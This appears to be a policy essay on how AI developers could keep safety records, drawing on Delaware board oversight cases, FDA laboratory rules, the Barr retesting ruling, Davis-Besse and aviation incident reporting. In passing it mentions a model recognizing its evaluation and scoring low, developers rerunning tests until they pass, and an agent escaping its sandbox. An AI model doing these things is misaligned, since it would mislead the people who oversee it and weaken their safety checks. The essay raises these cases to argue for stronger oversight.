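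Officers must try in good faith to set up information systems in their own areas and deal with red flags or report them upward. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith, as LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* explains. At an AI developer, the officer in charge of safety would probably have to make sure that serious evaluation results and incidents reach the chief executive or the board.

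The court still dismissed the McDonald's shareholders' entire suit in March 2023, including the claims against the directors, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) describes how the demand futility rule ended the case against Fairhurst. Because the directors could still judge the matter fairly, they got to decide whether the company sued him. An officer may therefore owe the duty but face little risk of being sued, as long as the board can judge the matter fairly.

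Shareholders usually get their evidence from the company itself. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect certain books and records, and Clovis handed over about 3,000 pages. According to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the court in the Boeing case said it could reasonably infer that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from such documents did not exist. A board that spends hours on safety but leaves it out of the minutes may therefore appear never to have discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses the importance of documenting these discussions.

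The duty of oversight gives boards a strong reason to keep records of their own work, but a much weaker reason to keep the underlying evidence, such as the transcripts behind an evaluation score. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights under section 220 mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations, so shareholders are unlikely to obtain those transcripts unless their suit survives a motion to dismiss.

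### The argument that AI developers' boards already owe this duty

None of these opinions is about AI, but together they support a fairly simple argument:

1. Delaware law governs the developer's directors.
2. Under that law, directors must try in good faith to have a reporting system for risks that are critical to the company, particularly where the law regulates those risks.
3. Model safety is such a risk for a company that trains the most capable models.
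4. The evidence about model safety is in evaluations, red-team records and incident logs, which directors will not see unless someone brings it to them.
5. The directors must therefore try to have a system that brings them the important parts of this evidence, and must not knowingly ignore what it shows.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, but not every developer is. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Unlike the accounting and disclosure rules, the duty to have safety information reach directors applies to OpenAI.

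The second premise follows closely from *Marchand* and *Clovis*. The third needs more support. It is quite strong for Anthropic, because nearly all of its business depends on its models and it has warned investors that it might have to withdraw one. Alphabet could reply that it earns most of its money from advertising. But commercial aircraft brought in only 45% of Boeing's revenue in 2019, so a product can apparently be critical to a company without being its only one.

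"Model safety" is a broader term than "food safety", and a board doesn't need to hear about every rude or inaccurate answer. The argument that safety information must reach directors is most convincing for problems that could badly damage the company, such as a model that can help build weapons, an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, or a safeguard that has been off for months.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute, because directors can't tell from using a chatbot whether it would help someone make a pathogen, and most of them never see an agent's transcripts. If the argument works, it establishes only that the board must make a genuine attempt to set up a reporting system, not which tests to run or what score is too high.

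### Objections

Directors are rarely held liable for poor oversight. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and a Delaware judge wrote in a 2023 case that such claims "should be reserved for extreme events", according to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*. Even the rulings in *Marchand*, *Clovis* and *Boeing* only allowed shareholders to continue their lawsuits. Allen thought the high bar was good for shareholders because capable people would otherwise refuse to become directors.

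A duty can change what boards do even if directors rarely lose in court. A settlement as large as Boeing's $237.5 million gets directors' attention, and law firms turned these decisions into advice almost immediately. Within months of *Marchand*, for example, Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) recommended board practices to food companies in *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout*. The effect on directors personally is probably smaller than Boeing's settlement suggests, since insurers paid it.

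A more serious problem is that courts enforce the duty more readily when a company breaks the law than when it takes a bad business risk. Slights drew this distinction in *Clovis*, citing a 2009 decision that dismissed claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Until recently, few laws dealt specifically with the safety of AI models, so a board that ignored a worrying test result could have argued that it was weighing the risk of a release against the benefits, as boards are supposed to do.

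Supporters of the argument can reply that the new state laws supply the missing legal obligation. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that sees its company departing from that framework would be in much the same position as the directors of Clovis, which also chose its own standard and had to follow it once it agreed on the trial's terms with the FDA.

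This reply seems right to me about the statutes, but the statutes don't cover everything that matters. A framework that commits a developer only to "consider" test results is hard to violate, and a risk it leaves out may remain an ordinary business risk.

Only shareholders can bring these suits, and only for harm to the company. Zurn acknowledged in *Boeing* that the "primary victims" were the people who died and their families, but the case was about the billions of dollars Boeing and its investors lost. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital and the developer never pays for the damage, its shareholders may have nothing to recover. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but this doesn't give those people a right to sue. They have to rely on other laws, and on public officials to enforce those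 laws.

The hardest objection to answer is that a token reporting system may be enough. AmSouth's directors escaped liability even though a regulator had found their oversight inadequate, and the claim that Clovis had no reporting system failed because it had a compliance committee. But *Marchand* sets a minimum, because manuals and audits lower in the company did not make up for the lack of any process at board level. Under *Clovis*, directors also risk liability if they ignore real information that reaches them.

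Neither case deals well with regular reports that contain very little information. Suppose an AI developer's board has a safety committee that sees a slide every quarter showing that all models passed their tests. The directors have a reporting system and have seen no red flags, so a suit against them would probably fail, even if the tests were poor or staff had chosen the formula that made the results look best. The duty of oversight does not specifically require anyone to keep the test data behind the slide.

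## Drug and chemical testing, raw data and failed tests

Companies that test the safety of drugs and chemicals in the United States must keep the data behind their conclusions. The rules date from the 1970s, when investigators found that one of the country's largest private testing laboratories had invented some of its results.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of those done in private American laboratories. In some of them, staff fed a chemical to rats for two years and looked for harm such as tumors. Wild rats got into the rooms and chewed on the caged animals. Dead rats rotted before anyone could examine them, and staff replaced some with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that when nobody had weighed the rats, his supervisor made up weights for the report.

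Customers could also influence the wording of reports. In 1975 a draft report called one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked the laboratory to write that it "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and the laboratory's president agreed.

In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago found three former officials of the laboratory guilty of mail fraud, and two of them also guilty of making false statements to the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The same article reports that other laboratories later found the products in the case safe. Nobody could have known this from the original reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency had approved some pesticides on the basis of the laboratory's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting (EPA, 1983).

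### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, after its inspectors found that some safety studies were too poorly run to rely on. The EPA set similar standards for pesticides and other chemicals in 1983.

The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), Part 58 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to animal and other laboratory safety studies meant to support an application to the agency. Before a study starts, the laboratory must have a written protocol that states its purpose, its methods, how it will control bias and which statistics it plans to use. Staff can change the protocol later, but the study director must sign and date the change, give the reason and keep it with the original. An inspector can then compare the study's report with the protocol, though a protocol can't stop a company from reporting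 something other than what it planned, as the Clovis case suggests.

The study director is a named scientist responsible for the whole study, including interpreting and reporting its results. A separate quality assurance unit inspects the work in progress and checks the final report against the raw data. Members of the unit may not take part in any study they inspect.

The quality assurance unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory and its current status. If someone started a study, disliked the early results and quietly dropped it, the schedule would still list it. However, the rules don't cover basic exploratory studies, so a company can run informal tests first without listing them.

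Raw data means the original observations needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report. Staff must sign or initial each handwritten entry and date it on the day they make it. If a technician records a rat's weight as 310 grams and later corrects it to 301, the first number must stay readable, and the technician must sign and date the change and give the reason for it. An inspector who finds forty such corrections that all make the chemical look safer has good reason to question them. To correct the final report, the study director must identify the changed part and explain the change in a signed amendment.

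The EPA's version for industrial chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of study results*, also requires laboratories to keep correspondence about how to interpret the data. That would include Monsanto's request to change "slightly tumorigenic". Laboratories must keep the records for at least five or ten years, depending on why they did the test. The FDA's periods can be shorter. For instance, the duty can end two years after a drug is approved, when patients may have only just started taking it.

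FDA inspectors can read and copy almost all of these records, including the raw data, but not the quality assurance unit's own notes on the problems it found. This exemption lets reviewers write frankly, and it partly addresses the fear, raised in the SolarWinds case, that regulators will use honest internal criticism against a company. The agency can still ask management to certify that the unit carried out its inspections and that someone followed them up.

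If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory whose violations have undermined its studies. These penalties are strong because a company needs approval to sell a drug, and they would matter much less to an AI developer that needs no approval.

Good Laboratory Practice has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, the quality assurance unit usually works for the same company as the people it inspects, so it may face the same commercial pressure. Second, the rules mainly address whether a report matches the data, and much less whether the study was good. A laboratory can follow its protocol perfectly and still use too few rats to detect a rare tumor.

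### Data integrity and electronic records

Once a drug is in production, separate rules called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) cover how companies make and test each batch. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) says the agency expects data to be attributable (showing who did the work), legible, contemporaneous (recorded at the time of the work), original (the first record or a true copy of it) and accurate. The invented rat weights were not contemporaneous, original or accurate.

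The FDA also expects companies to keep the context of each result. The number 23 means nothing without a unit, and a laboratory may need to know which instrument produced it, when, and who ran the instrument. Some results also depend on choices that staff make after the measurement. In chromatography, for example, an instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and draws each one as a peak. The software may let an analyst redraw the baseline, which makes the peaks look larger or smaller. The audit trail should therefore include the settings, any reprocessing and the reason for it. AI developers face a similar problem when they regrade old transcripts with a new marking scheme.

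Part 11, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), covers companies that keep their required records on computers. They must check that their systems work reliably, limit who can use them, and automatically log the time of every entry, change and deletion. Changes must not hide earlier entries, and companies must keep this log, called the audit trail, for at least as long as the record itself. An electronic signature must show the person's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship.

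Part 11 protects records that other FDA rules require, but it doesn't say which records a company must make. A law that copied only Part 11 for AI would protect whatever transcripts a developer chose to save, so the developer could avoid most of the burden by saving very few.

### The Barr Laboratories case

A company with accurate records still has to work out what it should do when a product fails a test. The main American court decision on this, from 1993, concerns Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker with plants in New York and New Jersey. In 1992 FDA inspectors listed 122 criticisms of the two plants, and the government asked a court to suspend or recall many of Barr's products.

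In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, heard by Judge Alfred Wolin in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, the government and the drug maker disagreed about what counts as a failure. They argued mostly about assays, which measure how much of the active ingredient a drug contains. A typical specification allows between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label.

The government argued that a single result outside the specification fails the batch unless the company can show the result is invalid. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the bad result. The government also accused Barr of throwing out failing results as laboratory errors just because a retest had passed.

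Wolin rejected the government's rule as extreme, since it would condemn a batch if one tablet in a million failed. But he found that Barr's past investigations fell far short of what the regulations required. At best, Barr had looked into some failures without writing down what it did. Wolin held that a company must investigate before it retests, starting with the analyst and a supervisor reviewing the notebook, the calculations and the instrument together. The company must keep a written record of each step and finish within thirty business days. If it finds no error, it can retest more extensively, but it must already have set a stopping point in its procedure. If the results are still unsatisfactory at that point, it must reject the batch.

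Barr had also left failing results out of the studies it used to show that its manufacturing process was reliable. Wolin held that a company may exclude a result from such a study only if an investigation has traced it to an analyst's or operator's mistake. If later tests merely cast doubt on the result, it has to stay in.

The FDA added parts of the ruling to its guide for inspecting drug laboratories, according to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*. Pink Sheet also reports that a later consent order required Barr to send the FDA its out-of-specification results unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error. Barr had to send them within three working days of finding the cause or 30 days of the first result, whichever came earlier.

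### Why a pass after several tries proves little

Suppose a bad batch has a 30% chance of passing any single test. If the company can test up to five times and stop at the first pass, the batch is rejected only if it fails all five tests, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The bad batch therefore has about an 83% chance of getting through.

Suppose a good batch passes each test with probability 0.95. Under the government's rule in *Barr*, a single unexplained failure would reject the batch. If the tests are independent, both rules get worse as the number of tests increases, as the table shows.

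| Number of tests | Bad batch passes at least once | Good batch fails at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

If any passing result is enough to accept a batch, a company can get nearly every bad batch through by retesting it. Rejecting a batch for any failure makes companies that test more thoroughly lose more good batches, since each extra test is another chance for a good batch to fail. I think Wolin was therefore right to reject both rules and require a plan that takes all the results into account.

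An FDA inspector testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, would not be enough to overcome an unexplained failure, but seven out of eight might be. After one failure, the bad batch in this example would pass the next seven tests about once in 4,600 attempts. The good batch would pass all seven about 70% of the time, so requiring seven passes would still hold up many good batches.

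Discarding the failed results also destroys most of the evidence. The bad batch is about 12,000 times more likely than the good one to fail four times and then pass. But if the file records only that the batch passed within five tries, it barely distinguishes the two, because the bad batch passes within five tries 83% of the time and the good one nearly always does.

### What a company must do after a failed test

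The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) sets out a procedure based on these ideas. Most of the guidance's details are recommendations, but binding regulations require companies to investigate. A company has to investigate even if it rejects the batch, because the same fault may have affected other batches.

The analyst keeps the tested material and tells a supervisor, who looks for a laboratory error without assuming there was one. If the supervisor finds no clear error, the company's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, takes over. It brings in manufacturing, engineering and any other department that might be involved, and reviews how the company made the batch.

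A retest is appropriate when, for example, the company suspects that an instrument malfunctioned or that someone diluted the sample incorrectly. The retest uses material from the original sample, and the plan should often include a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. The company must set the maximum number of retests in advance and shouldn't change it after seeing the results. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures.

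If the investigation clearly identifies a laboratory error, the retest replaces the original result, but the company must still keep the original data and an explanation. If it finds no error, the company has no scientific basis for discarding the failed result, and every result goes to the quality unit.

The company also can't average a failing result with passing retests to get a pass. Suppose the specification is 90% to 110%, the first test gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average is 90%, which is a pass, but the retests suggest that the first result was about right and the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they suggest that the measurements may be unreliable. Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell these two cases apart, or know that anything had gone wrong in either.

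A company can sometimes release a batch despite an unexplained failed test. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error and nothing unusual in the production records, and the other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. It should still look for ways to prevent any laboratory error that may have caused that result.

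These limits apply to tests that decide whether a batch can be sold. After rejecting a batch, a company can test it as often as it likes to find out what went wrong.

### How far this carries over to AI evaluations

The retest calculation also applies to AI, where the temptation to retest may be greater because rerunning an evaluation is often cheap and easy. A developer can also change the prompt, the grading model or the software around the model between runs. A developer is testing into compliance if it keeps making changes until the model passes and reports only the last run, even if each change is sensible.

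The purpose of a test determines which results deserve suspicion. If a developer wants to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, one real success in twenty attempts is important evidence, and trying harder to get a success is good elicitation. A low score lets the developer release the model with fewer safeguards, so a rule for AI should be strictest about repeating a test until the model looks safe.

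The FDA advises analysts who make an obvious mistake, such as spilling part of a sample, to record it immediately rather than finish the test to see the result. This advice would also work well for AI evaluations. If a tool breaks during one, staff should record the fault before they know whether the score is convenient. They could then rerun the test, but they would have to keep the failed run and its transcript.

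The biggest difference is that drug companies have validated methods. The regulations require companies to show that a test is accurate, sensitive, specific and reproducible. A laboratory can prepare a sample with a known amount of a drug and check that the assay finds that amount. AI developers rarely have a model whose true abilities they know, so checking an evaluation's accuracy is much harder. Repeated tests are therefore weaker evidence for AI models than for drugs. The seven retests around 99% are convincing because the company already knows that the method works. Seven low scores from an AI model may agree just as closely because every run used the same poor prompt, or because the model recognized the test each time.

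Drug tests also have set limits, without which a result cannot be said to fail. Most AI evaluations have no such limit, but a developer could set its own. The FDA's definition of an out-of-specification result already includes results that miss a limit the manufacturer set itself. Under a similar rule, a developer that promised extra safeguards above a score of 50% would have to investigate a score of 53%.

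Microbiological assays, which measure a drug's effect on living microorganisms, give much more variable results than chemical assays. The US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets drug standards, prefers averages for these tests, and it lets companies use statistical tests to identify extreme results in biological assays. These assays seem like a better model for AI evaluations, which also vary from run to run. The FDA still expects companies to decide in advance how many measurements go into an average and how much they may differ. Companies may average results if the original method calls for it, but not to turn a failed test into a pass.

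*Barr* suggests that AI developers could have duties like these before anyone has validated their tests. The regulations didn't specify how many retests a company could run, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey described an industry "mired in uncertainty and conflict". Judge Wolin declined to choose a number, but he still required Barr to investigate its failures, write down what it found and decide in advance when to stop testing. An AI developer could do all three with the imperfect evaluations it has now.

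## Nuclear plants and aviation, where small problems are logged early

The drug rules mostly apply when a company tests something. Nuclear plants and airlines also have to record problems that turn up during ordinary work, and most of these never harm anyone. Plant workers report leaks, worn parts and skipped steps, and pilots report wrong turns on taxiways. Serious accidents are rare in both industries, so a company that learned only from them would learn very slowly. But early logging depends on people writing down their own mistakes, which they may not do if they expect someone to use the record against them.

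### How a corrective action program works

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant notices a white crust on a valve. She files a condition report, a short description of anything that looks wrong. Anyone who works at the plant, including contractors, can file one without knowing the cause or showing that the problem matters.

An operator on shift first checks whether the equipment can still do its safety job and whether the plant has to tell the regulator. A group of managers, which at many plants meets every working day, then grades the report by significance and assigns it to a department. The department fixes minor problems and closes the report. For serious problems, a team looks for the root cause, which can take weeks. If a valve leaked, for example, the team asks why it leaked, why earlier inspections missed the fault and whether other valves have it too.

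Each fix has an owner and a due date, and after a serious problem someone checks months later that the fix worked. Staff also label reports by equipment and cause to look for trends. For example, eight leaks in valves from the same supplier suggest a common fault, even though a single leak may mean little.

The legal basis is Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules. The NRC licenses and inspects American plants. The appendix covers activities that affect safety-related equipment, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. Its Criterion XVI requires plants to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures and defects. If a condition is significant, the plant must also find the cause, prevent a repeat, and document and report all of this to management. The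 NRC has a nearly identical rule for storing spent fuel, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. § 72.172 Corrective action*.

Criterion XVII requires enough records to provide evidence of the quality of the work. An inspection record must at least identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency. Neither criterion mentions condition reports or screening meetings, which the industry developed to comply. A law for AI developers could similarly require them to find and fix problems promptly without prescribing the software they use to do it.

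A separate rule, NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires information that a plant gives the agency, or that the rules require it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A false entry in a required internal record can therefore break the law even if the company never sends it to anyone. The word "material" makes this rule more lenient about small errors than the accounting rule, which has no minimum amount.

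### Which problems go to the regulator, and how fast

American plants typically log several thousand condition reports a year, and some log more than 10,000. They report very few of these to the NRC. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* cites an agency estimate of 563 event notification forms a year, which covers research reactors, fuel facilities and other license holders as well as power plants. Even if all 563 came from the country's 50 or so power plants, each plant would average about eleven. A plant with 5,000 condition reports would then be notifying the NRC about roughly one in every 450.

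The deadline depends on how serious the event is. The first three deadlines in the table come from eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and the last comes from eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system*.

| Deadline | Examples of what triggers it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its operating limits to deal with one | Call |
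| 4 hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require, or its protection system unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor | Call |
| 8 hours | Staff discover a condition that could have stopped a system from cooling the reactor or containing radioactive material | Call |
| 60 days | Most of the events above, and some others | Written report |

These rules cover near misses. A plant must report a condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from working, even if nobody ever needed the system. But if one pump fails while a second pump in the same system could have done the job, the plant generally doesn't have to report the failure on this ground. The failure still needs a condition report, because the next one might leave no working pump.

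The written report must give the cause of each failure, if known, how staff discovered the problem, what other equipment was available, what the plant will do to prevent a repeat, and any similar past events at the plant. A plant can't reliably identify those past events without a searchable log. During an event, staff must also immediately tell the NRC about any plant behavior they don't understand. A similar rule would make sense for AI developers, who often see behavior they can't yet explain.

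Part 21 of the NRC's rules covers safety defects and applies to suppliers as well as plants. Under eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a company has 60 days from discovering a possible defect to evaluate it or send the NRC an interim report. After the evaluation, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to do so in writing. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the first notice arrives after about 69 days and the written one after about 97. That is slow, but the duty of oversight sets no fixed deadline for telling someone senior about a safety problem, and the 737 factory engineer's warning never reached Boeing's board.

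For plants under construction, eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* starts the reporting period at "discovery", which it defines as completing the documentation that first identifies a deviation. An engineer who delays the paperwork therefore delays the deadline. Another part of the accuracy rule gives a plant two working days to tell the NRC about information with significant safety implications. But a plant breaks that rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*. Criterion XVI partly closes this gap by requiring plants to identify problems promptly.

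The NRC is relaxing some of its reporting rules. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) announced that the agency would stop citing plants for failing to make five kinds of non-emergency call, including those about conditions that could have disabled a safety system. Plants generally still have to send a written report within 60 days for three of the five kinds. The policy was to last until November 23, 2026, or until new rules removed the requirements. The NRC expects it to save money without affecting safety.

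A further proposal, from September 2026, would reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). An earlier one would let some applicants replace Appendix B with a new quality assurance framework (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Final versions of both are expected in early 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). NRC staff have also recommended changes that could reduce direct inspection hours at plants by 38% (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). If the agency receives fewer reports and inspects less, it will depend more on plants to keep honest logs, which Davis-Besse, in Ohio, did not do.

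### Davis-Besse

The cooling water in Davis-Besse's reactor contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. Control rods enter this kind of reactor through nozzles, which are tubes in the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and leaves boric acid on the head.

In the spring of 2000, during a refueling shutdown, staff photographed reddish-brown deposits running down from openings around the head and attached the pictures to a condition report. Boric acid is normally white, so the color suggested rust. Workers then tried to wash the head, but hard deposits remained when their allotted time ran out. The plant's records nevertheless said that workers had removed the boric acid and that an inspection had found no damage to the head.

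The records contained other signs. Boric acid kept clogging the building's air coolers. Rust clogged the filters on a radiation monitor so quickly that staff had to replace them as often as every other day. Staff logged and handled these problems mostly as separate nuisances, and nobody connected them. An NRC inspector at the plant had also seen the condition report about the red deposits but hadn't recognized what it meant.

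In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked plants about their inspections. It wanted those most at risk to inspect again by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refueling shutdown, planned for the following spring. Its letters to the NRC made its earlier inspections seem much more complete than they were. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but they compromised and let it run until mid-February 2002.

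Inspectors then found cracks in several nozzles. While workers were repairing one in March, it moved, which should have been impossible in solid steel. When they cleared away the boric acid, they found a hole about the size of a football. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, to hold back water at very high pressure.

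The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. The next year FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries convicted an engineer and a former manager of deceiving the agency, and both received probation. The penalties were less than 6% of the shutdown's cost, so most of the financial pressure to be careful came from the damage itself.

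Davis-Besse had condition reports, a tracking system and a legal duty of accuracy. Its logging system worked when staff reported the red deposits, but failed when someone closed the problem on paper while the acid was still on the reactor head. An AI developer could make the same mistake by marking a jailbreak as fixed without attacking the safeguard again. The best protection is probably to require evidence before anyone closes a serious entry, such as photographs of the clean head or transcripts of the new attacks, and to have someone outside the responsible team check that evidence.

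### Reporting to a neutral body

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

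The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 by offering limited immunity to people who reported safety problems. But many pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over receiving the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what happened, with their name on a separate strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the writer with questions. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of having reported. NASA removes names and other identifying details before putting a report in its public database.

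The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence for a penalty, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension under certain conditions. The violation must be inadvertent and the person's first in five years, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

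NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently around 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports of runway mistakes could mean pilots are making more of them or just reporting them more often. NASA therefore warns against using the database to estimate how common a problem is.

The system's effect on accidents is hard to isolate. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of industry and government officials, reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But airlines also got better cockpit warnings, training and flight data in those years. Individual alerts have certainly led to repairs and changed procedures. This is good evidence that the reports are useful, but it doesn't show how many lives they have saved.

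### Records inside airlines and manufacturers

Part 5 of the FAA's rules also requires American airlines to run their own safety management systems. Under such a system, a company identifies hazards, assesses the risk, puts controls in place and monitors whether they work. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter airlines, some air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers. Each company must name an executive accountable for the system and give employees a confidential way to report hazards.

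Part 5 requires a company to keep each risk assessment for as long as the resulting control remains relevant, and the results of its monitoring for at least five years. For example, if an airline bans landings at a mountain airport in strong winds, it must keep the reasons for the ban while the ban is in use. AI developers could benefit from this rule, because a safeguard may stay in place long after the people who chose it have left. The weakness of Part 5 is that the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

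The EU requires more reporting to the authorities. Regulation 376/2014 lists the events that pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Organizations must also have a system for voluntary reports of smaller problems. National authorities pass the reports, without names, to a central European database that holds well over a million of them.

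### When frank records harm the people who write them

If an engineer writes, "This safeguard fails about a third of the time, and I should have caught it sooner," her manager could use it in her performance review, and a lawyer could read it to a jury. The objection to a strict recordkeeping duty is that it may make people write less, or too vaguely for the record to be useful. The SolarWinds case raised this problem for companies, but individuals have more to fear because they may lose their careers.

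Evidence from air traffic control supports the objection. Denmark introduced confidential reporting with immunity in 2001. According to the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, and reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The rise probably came from controllers reporting more incidents, not causing more. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon takeoff because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Dutch controllers reportedly filed about half as many reports afterward. Both are simple before-and-after comparisons, but together they suggest that fear of punishment strongly affects what people report.

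Under the EU regulation's "just culture" principle, employers may not penalize staff for what they report, and governments must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from these reports. Employers may still penalize wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law also applies, so a Dutch controller could still be prosecuted today.

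In the US, NRC rules prohibit nuclear employers from retaliating against anyone who raises a safety concern. The agency usually doesn't cite a plant for a minor violation if the violation wasn't wilful and the plant has entered it in its corrective action program, which gives plants a reason to log their own mistakes. When people or suppliers not covered by Part 21 report a defect, the NRC withholds their identity as far as the law allows, according to the eCFR.

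Reports are harder to protect in civil lawsuits. Many U.S. airlines have voluntary reporting programs, in which the airline, the FAA and usually a union review reports together. In a lawsuit over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida held in 1997 that such reports had qualified protection from disclosure. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect Comair's reports after a crash in Lexington, partly because Congress had not created such a privilege. Congress has since barred the FAA from releasing many voluntary reports to the public, but that doesn't settle what an airline must give the other side in court.

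Even good legal protection doesn't help much if staff don't trust it. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that some Boeing employees hesitated to report problems, partly because managers who decided on pay and discipline could also investigate the reports.

These protections reduce accountability. A pilot who files a report on time may avoid a suspension that another pilot would serve for the same mistake, and passengers on a flight that nearly crashed may never learn who was responsible. Removing identifying details also makes it harder to notice that several reports concern the same person. Less accountability is lost when the protection covers only the report. The FAA can still use radar data and cockpit recordings to establish a violation, and neither the American nor the European system protects someone who deliberately breaks the rules. The Davis-Besse convictions were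 for deceiving the NRC, not for filing an honest condition report. But supporters of the convicted engineer argued that he had pushed for a proper cleaning and that the company had made him a scapegoat.

AI developers could copy much of this. If a developer has to keep the transcripts, a law could limit the use of an engineer's frank notes against her, and investigators would still have evidence of what the model did. This protection would reduce accountability less than it does in aviation, where a pilot's report may be the only account of a mistake.

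Confidentiality would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A report that an agent had escaped its sandbox on a certain kind of test might identify the developer, and perhaps the team, even with names removed. Removing names would work better for common problems, such as faulty graders or broken monitoring, than for the unusual incidents that most need investigation.

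## Banks and brokers, from risk data to records that cannot be altered

A nuclear plant's operators can learn from a single report about a valve, but a bank may have to add up thousands of records before it knows whether it is in danger. In 2008, many banks couldn't do this in time. Suppose a bank's London office trades derivatives with a company, its New York office has lent the company money, and a subsidiary holds the company's bonds. If each of the three uses its own software and its own name for the company, nobody may know how much the bank would lose if the company failed.

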